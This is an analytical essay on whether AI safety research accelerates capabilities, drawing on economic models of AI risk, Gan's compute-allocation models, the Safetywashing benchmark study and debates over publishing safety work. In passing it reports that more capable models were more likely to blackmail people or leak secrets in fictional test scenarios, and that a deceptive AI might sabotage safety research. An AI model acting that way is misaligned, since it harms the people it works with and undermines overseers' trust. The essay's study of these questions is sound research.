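The economist Charles Jones (2024) reaches more cautious conclusions in some cases, even without counting future generations. His paper *The AI Dilemma* examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the basic case, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

The acceptable risk depends on how much people value becoming richer. Jones (2025) estimates it at 33 percent if the benefit of consumption is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If the benefit levels off faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more goods. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk is about 25 percent even when the benefit levels off faster. Different assumptions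 about death rates explain much of the gap between Jones and Bostrom, who assumes that they fall by a factor of 35.

Jones's model corresponds to ζ = 1, so its results depend on when AI progress stops, not how fast it goes before then. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing while safety improves. Houlden corrected the code in August 2025 because it had been finding plans that were better than similar plans but not the best overall. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

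Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and looks for the best budget for reducing the danger. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

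s/(1 − s) = η · δ · L

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk for a 1 percent increase in spending, δ is the risk, and L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With values that Jones considers conservative (η = 0.01, δ = 1 percent and L = 180), the best share is about 1.8 percent. His full calculation gives 15.8 percent with his main assumptions and an average above 8 percent when he varies them at random. But nobody knows how effectively spending reduces the risk, and if the risk is small and spending is ineffective, the best budget can be zero.

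These timelines are exogenous, meaning the risk arrives after a fixed period however much society spends. The same value of life still gives a dollar value for extra time. If a month of delay lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $10,000 to each American, before subtracting what they lose by getting AI's benefits a month later.

### Less time at every capability level

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that countries should not rush to build AGI before their rivals, even out of self-interest. One reason it gives is that when AI develops faster, safety has progressed less by the time AI reaches each capability level. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

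Supporters of faster development reply that safety research depends on having advanced models to study. This is a good reason to expect later months to be more productive, but faster development can still reduce total safety progress because researchers have less time with each generation of models. Suppose they make 5 units of progress a year with today's models and 20 a year with the next generation, and each generation lasts two years. They make 50 units in total. If development is twice as fast, each generation lasts one year and they make only 25. The total would not fall if progress came from the arrival of each new model rather than from the time spent studying it, or if faster development attracted enough extra safety researchers to compensate.

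The arithmetic is the same as for state risk. Staying longer at each level gives more time for safety research and also more time for something to go wrong, so the value of a month depends on which effect is larger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some dangers need a social response. Passing laws, negotiating with rival countries and adapting institutions take time, and better AI can speed them up only so much. Christiano's factor C, the relative harm of faster capability progress, also reflects the other preparation people could do in a month lost to that progress.

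They also point out that much safety research measures how dangerous AI is, which helps only if developers can stop if it turns out to be dangerous. An extra month is therefore worth more when someone is able and willing to act on the findings. Their argument is strongest against an all-out race, which would also divert people and compute from safety. Spillover of a few days a year shortens the time available but doesn't divert those resources.

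### Does safety research need calendar time?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, thinks calendar time is a key resource for alignment. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, as separate five-year projects. The other 100 are four projects that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

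If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, so a project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves too little, even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks theoretical work is especially serial, because researchers may need years to find the right concepts, and sometimes a new generation of researchers has to replace those concepts with better ones. By contrast, many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time.

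Christiano disagreed, and wrote that Soares had not really presented any evidence or argument that alignment is serial while capability research is parallel. This is slightly unfair, since Soares gives historical examples such as Einstein's work on general relativity. But they show only that some theoretical work takes years, not that alignment depends on such work more than capability research does.

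A commenter on Soares's post asked whether building AGI has a serial part too. If it does, safety research brings AGI forward only when it speeds up that part. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to think there is a serial part. Training runs and experiments include computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner.

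Even if Soares is right, the value of a month depends on how much serial work remains. Suppose the arrival rate of AGI is 10 percent a year and alignment needs five more years of serial work. Researchers then have a 61 percent chance of finishing in time, and delaying every possible arrival date by a month adds 0.5 percentage points. If the work needs 25 years, the chance is 8 percent and the extra month adds only 0.07 percentage points. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and thinks alignment needs decades of serial work should want a very long pause, and has little reason to worry about a few days of spillover.

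If five years of serial work remain, the working estimate of one to five days of spillover per year of safety research means a loss of 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points in the chance of success. To be worthwhile, the research only needs to directly raise the chance of success by more than that.

### Early months and late months

Christiano thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He thinks losing a week in 2018 did no major harm, because people were doing little that week to reduce the risk. The last months before advanced AI could be worth even more if AI systems can do much of the safety research.

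Suppose researchers make one unit of safety progress a month today and will make ten a month in the final year before AGI, with help from AI. If a new method brings every later milestone forward by a month, the final year still lasts a year. The lost month is an early one, so researchers lose one unit of progress. If the method instead shortens the final year by a month, they lose ten. A funder should therefore worry more about spillover that makes AI better at AI research, since this could shorten the final year in particular.

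An early delay can also backfire if companies make up the lost time later. If a slowdown adds six months now but shortens the final year by two months, researchers gain six units and lose 20.

The tenfold difference may be too large. If half the time on a safety project goes to steps that AI cannot shorten, speeding up the other half tenfold makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Trammell's point about serial experiments therefore applies to automated safety research as well as automated capability research.

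AI may also speed up capability research first. One forecaster rated five areas each of safety and capability research on how easily AI could make them ten times as fast. The ratings covered seven factors, including the length of tasks, the need for new ideas and the risk that a deceptive AI would sabotage the work. Capability research averaged 6.5 out of 10 and safety research 5.2, largely because capability researchers can measure success more easily. The main exception among the capability areas was pre-training, where a shortage of compute limits progress.

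The forecaster was very unsure how much weight each factor deserved. One commenter thought the ratings missed an advantage of safety research. Once AI can do tasks that take weeks, testing whether a new model is better at them will also take weeks, while many safety experiments will still be short. Anthropic's compute figures also give some reason for doubt. Safety's share of compute was twice as high in research that AI carried out as in research overall, though other companies may give safety less priority.

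If the forecast is right, the order in which AI speeds up capability and safety research could matter a great deal. Suppose capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and safety research only in 2032. In those two years, capability research would make what used to be 20 years of progress, while safety research would make two. Dangerous AI might then arrive before the most productive months of safety research begin, which would make an early month more valuable than it looks. Moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, as Bostrom suggests, works only if AI becomes useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to study.

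## What happens when safety and capability research share the same compute?

A donor has to estimate separately how far safety spending moves the arrival date of advanced AI and what the lost or gained time is worth. For an AI company, one decision about how to use its chips determines both. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so whether safety research delays advanced AI depends on whether the chips it uses would otherwise have served customers or trained a stronger model.

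Gan's model of this choice is the most detailed so far. He derives the arrival date from how the company divides its compute, rather than assuming a shift in the date.

### How compute sets the date

The model covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts. One company divides its compute, K, between capability research (a share x), safety research (s) and customers (i). These shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent at what Gan calls full speed. Total compute doubles every six months, whatever the company does.

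Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^0.5

Here x·K is the compute used for capability research, and the exponent is the research elasticity. φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and capability takes about 15 of them to get halfway.

This feedback complicates the effect of a cut, because a company that slows down also has weaker models to help with its research. Gan deals with this by using a "research clock", which counts accumulated research effort instead of months. Reaching a given capability level takes a fixed amount of effort on this clock, however quickly the company supplies it. With a constant research share, the effort accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, because the square root of compute doubles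 every 12 months. At full speed, the total after 18 months is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83. A company that halves its research share accumulates effort 1/√2 times as fast, so it finishes in month T, where

2^(T/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2 = 2.59

This gives T = 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ · [0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05)]

The constant σ is 0.086 a month. When safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company can learn from models it already uses. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and giving safety all the compute would make learning only 2.7 times as fast as it is at 5 percent.

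Capability and knowledge together determine the catastrophe hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The h term is state risk and the k term is transition risk. At full speed, each accounts for half of the total risk, and three quarters of that total falls in the last three months. A month of safety research at the usual share of compute reduces all later hazard by about 8 percent.

The total chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, as in Gan's race model. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment would be. The same example supposes that a system of risk limits could reduce the chance to about 40 percent, and Gan sets σ, the value of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve this reduction. The results follow from these guesses and are not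 evidence of how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works.

### Who gives up the compute?

Gan imagines a regulator who wants more safety research and has to take the compute from customers or from capability research. The regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe without delaying any capability level by more than 12 months or reducing service to customers by more than a set amount. In the main case, that amount is 11.5 percent of the service customers would otherwise receive during the period, or about two months' worth.

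If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent share and every capability level arrives on its original date. The budget is large enough to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the compute comes from capability research instead, each percentage point moved delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days.

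That delay has some value because it gives safety researchers extra time before each new level. Starting from the 14.8 percent plan, another point of safety compute reduces the hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. But taking it from capability research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when the period ends. How much the second wait hurts them depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. In the table, taking the point from customers counts as 100.

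| Source of one more point of safety compute | Cut in hazard | Services lost | Cut in hazard per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released chips | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 125 | 94 | 133 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute if customers can use 63.5 percent of the company's compute once the period is over. If they can use more, they lose a lot when the work finishes late, so it is better to take the compute from them now. If they can use less, it is better to take it from capability research. In the table's two cases, customers can use 95 percent and 45 percent.

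Several inputs move this threshold far enough to settle the question however many chips customers can use.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how many chips customers can use |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Research elasticity of 0.3 | 98.2% | Capability research |
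| Research elasticity of 1 | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Value of extra services diminishes faster (exponent 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9% | Capability research |

A cut in capability research delays progress less when that research already has most of the compute, or when progress responds weakly to compute. Capability research also becomes the better source of compute for safety when safety researchers need time more than chips, or when customers have so little compute left that losing more would hurt them badly. If safety research hardly works, extra time mostly adds state risk. Lowering the 75 percent risk to 25 percent does not move the threshold, and varying the period's length between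 9 and 36 months barely moves it.

The answer therefore depends on figures that nobody knows well. Once capability research has more than 64 percent of the compute, it is always the cheaper source. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that Anthropic should make room for extra safety research by slowing its capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's true share could be below 64 percent. Gan also cites an estimate that only about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research and development, in which case the answer for OpenAI depends on its customers.

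### When safety research also advances capabilities

Those results assume that safety research has no capability spillover. A toy calculation shows what changes if it does. Suppose the pace of capability progress is proportional to

√(x + β·s)

where β is how much a unit of safety compute advances capabilities compared with a unit of capability compute. Take β = 0.2, the ratio that the AI Futures Project's projection implies. At full speed, x + β·s is 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 51.

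| One percentage point moves to safety from | New x + β·s | Change in pace | End of an 18-month period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 51.2 | 0.2% faster | 16 hours sooner |
| Capability research | 50.2 | 0.8% slower | 2.7 days later |

The same safety research can therefore speed up progress or slow it down, depending on where its compute comes from. If a fraction q comes from capability research and the rest from customers, each point of compute moved to safety changes x + β·s by β − q. Safety research speeds up progress if q is less than β and slows it down if q is greater. With β at 0.2, it causes a delay if capability research supplies more than a fifth of the compute. The research elasticity affects the size of the shift but not its direction.

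The earlier estimate from Anthropic's own figures, that safety work delays the company by about 11 days a year, falls to about nine after allowing for spillover. This assumes that capability research would otherwise have used all the compute that went to safety. If the compute would otherwise have served customers, safety research speeds the company up by about two days a year. Anthropic has not published what it would have done with the chips, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth. It measures safety as a share of research compute, which may suggest that the two kinds of research compete for one budget, and that would make a delay more likely.

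The same reasoning applies to grants, which divert people rather than chips. A modeller therefore needs to know what safety spending displaces before deciding whether it brings AGI closer.

Spillover also limits how far a company can slow down by moving compute to safety. If it stops all dedicated capability research and gives those chips to safety, x + β·s falls from 51 to 0.2 × 55 = 11, but progress continues at 46 percent of full speed.

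### Not knowing whether there is spillover

Gan includes the same kind of spillover when he considers a regulator who has to commit to fixed shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models and whether danger continues after the period ends. In three of them safety research also advances capabilities, and the pace relative to full speed is

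√[(x + 0.2·s) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05)]

The full-speed period in the denominator stays at 18 months, so only additional safety compute changes the date. For each possibility, Gan defines regret as how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under the regulator's choice than under the best choice by someone who knew the truth. He then looks for the shares that minimize the largest regret.

With the 11.5 percent budget, if customers can use all the released chips, those shares are 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and the rest for customers. The regret is zero to two decimal places in the ten cases without spillover, and reaches 5.9 percentage points with spillover. If customers can use none of the released chips, the regret is at most 0.15 points without spillover and 4.9 points with it.

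Most of the 5.9 points of regret is a missed opportunity rather than harm done by spillover. If nothing else changes, spillover raises the risk under these shares only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, and by Gan's formula the period ends about six days sooner. But customers also get better models earlier, so they lose less than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would take more compute from them and spend it on safety, which would reduce the risk to about 53 percent.

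Spillover therefore lowers the best achievable risk in this model, whereas most people worry that it raises risk. But this result depends on a regulator who treats earlier models as compensation for customers and puts all of the savings into safety. A company that kept the savings would finish six days sooner with slightly more risk.

The exercise still gives a good reason to measure spillover. The regulator could eliminate the worst-case regret by learning whether spillover exists, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave that regret at 5.9 points. This comparison covers only one level of spillover and a limited range of productivity, and it assumes that the regulator can get the information for free.

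### Spending safety compute early

The 57.7 percent risk comes from keeping safety's share of compute constant. The regulator can lower the risk by moving safety research earlier. If safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for about the first year and 5 percent after that, the risk falls to 52.1 percent. With twelve stages instead of two, it falls to 51.0 percent, with safety starting at more than a third of compute and dropping to 5 percent by about month 15. Customers lose the same amount overall in each plan, and capabilities arrive on the same dates.

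Knowledge gained early protects the company for longer, which matters because most of the danger comes near the end of the period. Taking compute from customers also gives up less early on, when the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful. Cook and Corlouer's funder also spends early, but because AGI might arrive before the money has done any good. That reason does not apply to Gan's company, which knows when the period will end.

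Part of the advantage of going early comes from the model's questionable assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than on the number of chips. The company has eight times as much compute in the last month as in the first, yet a 5 percent share adds the same amount of knowledge in both. If learning depends on the number of chips instead, a given share adds less knowledge early on. The case for going early then rests on how much danger lies ahead and on the lower quality of early models, not on the growth of compute.

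The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late in AI development, when models are more dangerous and can help more with alignment. It notes that a constant limit on capability research adds most of its time earlier, at low capability levels.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a company should begin a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety research. After the pause, the company follows its original path a year late. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the company should pause immediately, which reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if productivity triples by the end of the period. If productivity stays the same but half of the early knowledge becomes useless for the strongest models, the best start is month two, though waiting until then gains almost nothing.

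Waiting helps noticeably only when both happen. The best pause then starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. A much larger rise in productivity would probably strengthen the case for waiting, so someone who expects AI to make safety research ten times as fast has more reason to agree with the AI Futures Project.

### If safety research works less well than expected

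That paper is mainly about a regulator who, without knowing how productive safety research is, promises to cap the monthly catastrophe hazard and to limit how late any capability level can arrive. In the main example, the cap is about 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined, and the longest permitted delay is 12 months.

Without any safety research, the hazard from the strongest model in the example would be 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers therefore have to halve the hazard nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip working on safety, so reaching the ceiling takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both commitments.

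Gan also gives a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats the full-speed development path. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it to keep up the original pace, and the rest can go to safety research. At 69 percent productivity, this leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers, 4.1 percent, starts with 7.5 months of safety research.

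The type of rule also determines whether the productivity of safety research affects when advanced AI arrives. If a regulator fixes the shares of compute for safety and capability research, the productivity of safety research changes the risk but not the arrival date. If the regulator caps the risk instead, the company has to slow down until its models are safe enough. Gan finds that a company that slows down to meet the cap falls up to 12 months behind if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under a cap, doubling the productivity of safety research could therefore bring advanced AI forward by more than a year, even without any capability spillover.

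Slowing down can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how productive safety research is. One of the fixed rules gives capability research 7.7 percent of compute and safety research 25 percent, which delays the end of the period by a year. At the assumed productivity, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 16 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, the same rule raises the chance to about 80 percent, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level.

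Spillover can be much more harmful under a cap than under fixed shares. Without spillover, Gan's cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points. With spillover of β = 0.2, a cap adjusted to cause the same 12-month delay raises the chance by 23.9 points. This is probably because safety research then also advances capabilities, so a company that needs to go very slowly must cut safety research too. With fixed shares, again adjusted to cause the same delay, spillover doesn't change the reduction in risk. But Gan models only one simple way of obeying the cap, and a company that planned ahead might do much better.

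### What the model assumes

Both papers follow a single company. Rivals appear only as a limit on how late that company can be, so the model leaves out how they respond. In Gan's work on racing companies, rivals only partly slow down when one company holds back, so the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does. This matters for the claim that taking chips from customers delays nothing, because in practice the lost revenue would eventually shrink the budget for capability research. Gan defends the assumption by noting that companies mostly buy compute under long commitments made well in advance. The assumption is reasonable over 18 to 30 months, but less so for a safety programme that lasts a decade.

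The equations for capability, knowledge and hazard are assumptions too. In the main case, the danger disappears once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. If the state risk instead continues from its final level and declines only as safety researchers learn more, the shares chosen for the 11.5 percent budget leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. The main case also assumes that capability research stops once AI outperforms top experts, which frees its chips for customers. If a company continued the research, it would free no chips, so delay would harm customers less and capability research would look like a better source of compute for safety.

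The period starts when AI can already automate coding, and the model takes that starting date as given. Earlier safety research could change both when the period starts and how long it lasts.

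## Can safety research be chosen or published so that it does not speed up capabilities?

Gan's model gives all safety research the same spillover, but real projects differ in how much they speed up capabilities. A funder who could identify projects with less spillover could reduce the effect on AI timelines without spending less. Regulators could also change what companies gain from the spillover by deciding who can see the results.

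### Favouring safety over capabilities

The usual advice is differential technological development, or speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* recommends that safety researchers watch for capability spillover and favour work that speeds up safety more than capabilities.

But advancing safety more than capabilities is not enough if Christiano is right that a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. On that guess, a project that moves the whole safety field ahead by ten days is worth funding only if it brings AGI forward by less than one day. If it brought AGI forward by five days, it would do five times as much harm as good, even though it advanced safety by twice as many days.

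To test a single training method, researchers could follow the steps for measuring B, but compare models trained with and without the method on safety as well as general ability. They would also have to estimate whether making models larger would have solved the safety problem anyway.

Even this comparison can miss spillover. InstructGPT's early drop in scores on standard language tests would have suggested that the research reduced capabilities, even though it made the product much easier to sell.

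### The Safetywashing study

Comparing existing models is cheaper. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) does this to find out whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, measure anything other than general capability. The title means presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

The study tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to hold conversations. All were openly available, from families such as Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen. The study scored each model on 12 tests of general ability, covering knowledge, mathematics, common sense and reasoning.

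Ren and colleagues first rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test results that varies most from model to model:

capability score of model i = Σ w_j · z_ij

Here z_ij is model i's rescaled result on test j, and w_j is the weight on that test. This one number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in results among chat models and 78 percent among base models.

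Finally, they scored the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between these scores and capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two scores put the models in the same order, and −100 percent means the orders are opposite. They also calculated the safety scores' correlation with training compute where they had an estimate. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

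| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% | 77% |
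| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29% | 3% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31% | −15% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

QuALITY and GPQA are included because researchers used them to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

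Whether a safety property appears to correlate with capabilities can depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20 percent. The Brier score combines calibration with a term that improves as the model gets more answers right. A company can therefore improve its Brier score by training a more accurate model whose confidence is no better calibrated.

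They also listed plausible arguments for and against working on most of these areas, and found that these arguments predicted the correlations badly. For example, people give similar reasons for studying every kind of attack on a model, but resistance to older attacks that reword a question rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

The very high and very low correlations are convincing, but those near the 40 percent line are less so. With 26 independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 40 percent runs from about 0 to 69 percent. The models were not really independent, since eight came from the Qwen family.

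### What later studies found

Two of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues counted as safety benchmarks are now used to measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. It finds only a weak link between these ratings and how inclined models are to behave unsafely.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) use GPQA in the same way in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, along with MMLU, a general knowledge test. They ran up to 22 newer models through four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a 71 percent correlation with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16 percent.

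That second figure had been 85 percent for the first nine models they tested. They also found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks in seven models, with a correlation of −64 percent, but it disappeared when they tested 18. When they picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the selections gave a correlation of at least 50 percent, positive or negative. A funder should therefore ignore a correlation based on a handful of models.

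Funders cannot apply a single correlation between safety and capability to every project. More capable models did better at ordinary customer service tasks, but were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −44 percent in 21 models and −16 percent in an expanded set of 40. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that agents that follow instructions better are generally safer in long computer tasks, though it excludes attempts in which the agent failed to carry out the task.

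### Why a correlation does not measure spillover

None of these correlations shows that safety research speeds up capabilities. Taller schoolchildren tend to read better because they tend to be older, but reading lessons do not make children taller. Similarly, a company that trains a larger model on more data will usually raise both its MMLU and TruthfulQA scores, but we cannot infer from this what happens to the MMLU score when a researcher finds a new way to make models truthful.

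A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capabilities is better evidence about how much a project benefits safety than about how much it speeds up capabilities. If larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, research on misconceptions adds less to safety. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend working on problems that will remain as models grow. A high correlation can also mean that the benchmark misses the real problem, since a model can recognise moral norms without following them.

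A low correlation with capability does not guarantee low spillover either. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, but solving the problem could remove a developer's reason to hold back a model that people might misuse.

Experiments that change a model are more informative. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability alone would predict. This suggests that researchers can improve safety separately from capabilities, although a full test of spillover would also have to measure how the training affected capabilities.

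### Should researchers avoid topics or withhold results?

Some people think the safest policy is to publish almost nothing. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argues that nearly all AI research is more useful to people building powerful AI than to people trying to make it safe, because the first group is much larger and has more resources. Leake also argues that even small effects matter because they add up, and recommends that researchers share their ideas privately with people they trust or, if they cannot, keep quiet.

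One commenter replied that AI companies are rarely held back by a lack of ideas. They have far more than they can try, and they mostly ignore new ones that come without strong evidence. Knowing which ideas work would help them more. If the commenter is right, a researcher has little reason to hide a speculative idea, but more reason to hide an experiment that shows how to train a model with half the compute.

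Another commenter asked what would happen if secrecy halved the speed of safety research. Christiano's formula gives a rough answer. If safety researchers are a tenth of the field and B is 0.1, each month of their work advances capabilities by 0.003 months after his correction. If a month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, eliminating that spillover is worth 0.03 months of safety research. Secrecy would lose half a month, about 17 times as much. It would break even only if B were about 1.7, which would mean that safety researchers advance capabilities more through their safety work than they would by working on capabilities directly.

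Avoiding risky topics also sacrifices a lot of safety progress. Christiano guessed that giving up 30 percent of safety topics is at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down. Diminishing returns make this plausible. Suppose there are ten equally valuable topics, and output in each is proportional to effort raised to the power 0.3, Cook's best guess for research spending. Cutting effort by 30 percent in every topic lowers total output by 10 percent. Dropping three topics and the people who work on them lowers it by 30 percent. If those people move to the other seven topics instead, output still falls by 22 percent.

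Even if the three abandoned topics caused all the harm from spillover, avoiding them would prevent harm equal to only 1 percent of the value of safety research, on Christiano's own estimate, and would lose 22 percent of that value.

The case for avoiding a few unusual projects is much stronger. Suppose one topic in a hundred causes half of all spillover, and dropping it and moving its researchers elsewhere reduces safety output by 0.7 percent. If the total harm from spillover is 1 percent of the benefit of safety research, dropping the topic avoids harm equal to 0.5 percent of that benefit, which is close to even. If the total harm is 10 percent of the benefit, the top of Christiano's uncorrected range, dropping the topic avoids 5 percent and is clearly worthwhile.

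It is hard to know in advance which safety topics will speed up capabilities. As Habryka remembers it, Christiano and others did not expect RLHF to matter much commercially. Before publication, a reviewer can still ask the narrower question of whether a result would save a capability team a lot of compute this year. Most safety papers probably would not.

Withholding a safety method also reduces its benefit, because developers cannot use a method they don't know about. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was plausibly good for both present and future people. He was more worried about openly sharing source code and general scientific results, which could tighten the race between developers.

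### A minimum share for published safety research

A regulator who wants companies to do more safety research has to decide which research qualifies. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could do this reliably, partly because companies know much more about their own research than the regulator does. In August 2026 it suggested using publication instead.

This is the purpose of its proposed rule that companies use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research. The rule would also reserve 70 percent for outside customers and leave 5 percent for capabilities. A company would have to either publish the results and code of its safety research or donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

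The AI Futures Project hopes that requiring companies to publish their safety research will remove the incentive to label capability projects as safety research. A company that can keep the results of such a project secret gains an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish them, it pays for all the compute and its rivals benefit too. If so, inspectors would mainly have to check whether the company published the work.

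The starting minimum of about 5 percent would require little extra safety compute from Anthropic, whose safety research already takes roughly 4 percent of its total compute, assuming that all compute not used to serve paying customers goes to research. Publishing the results would be a larger change. Companies could keep some code secret with prior approval, for example if it revealed a model's design. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions, but the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was published. The regulator would raise the minimum only if the research was improving safety without advancing capabilities too much.

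Publication could make the research less relevant. A company will not want to use its best production code in an experiment if it has to publish that code. Its safety teams might study older or simpler systems instead, and miss problems that appear only in the newest ones.

Gan's formula for safety learning suggests that a regulator who raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent would speed up learning by 62 percent if the work stayed equally useful. If publication made the work that needs dedicated compute less than 45 percent as useful, the company would learn more slowly than it did with a 5 percent share and no publication.

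### Does publication slow the whole field?

Requiring publication discourages companies from disguising capability research as safety research, but it cannot deter accidental spillover. If a safety team discovered a better training method by accident, it would have to share the method with every rival.

The next table compares the two effects for three equal companies under the full proposal. It assumes that the research elasticity is one half, that companies make different discoveries, and that published safety research has a spillover of 0.2 per unit of compute, as in the AI Futures Project's projection. The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published nearly all their research, and 47 percent if researchers worked behind a security boundary that they could leave. Those guesses concern leaks to secret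 AI projects under an imagined agreement between the United States and China, so they are only an illustration here. With publication, each company's effective capability research is 5 + 0.2 × 25 × (1 + 2 × 0.67), or 16.7 percent of its compute.

| Spillover if safety research stays secret | Effect of publication if no secrets leak | Effect of publication if 47% leaks anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2: all the safety research is genuine | Progress 29% faster | Progress 7% faster |
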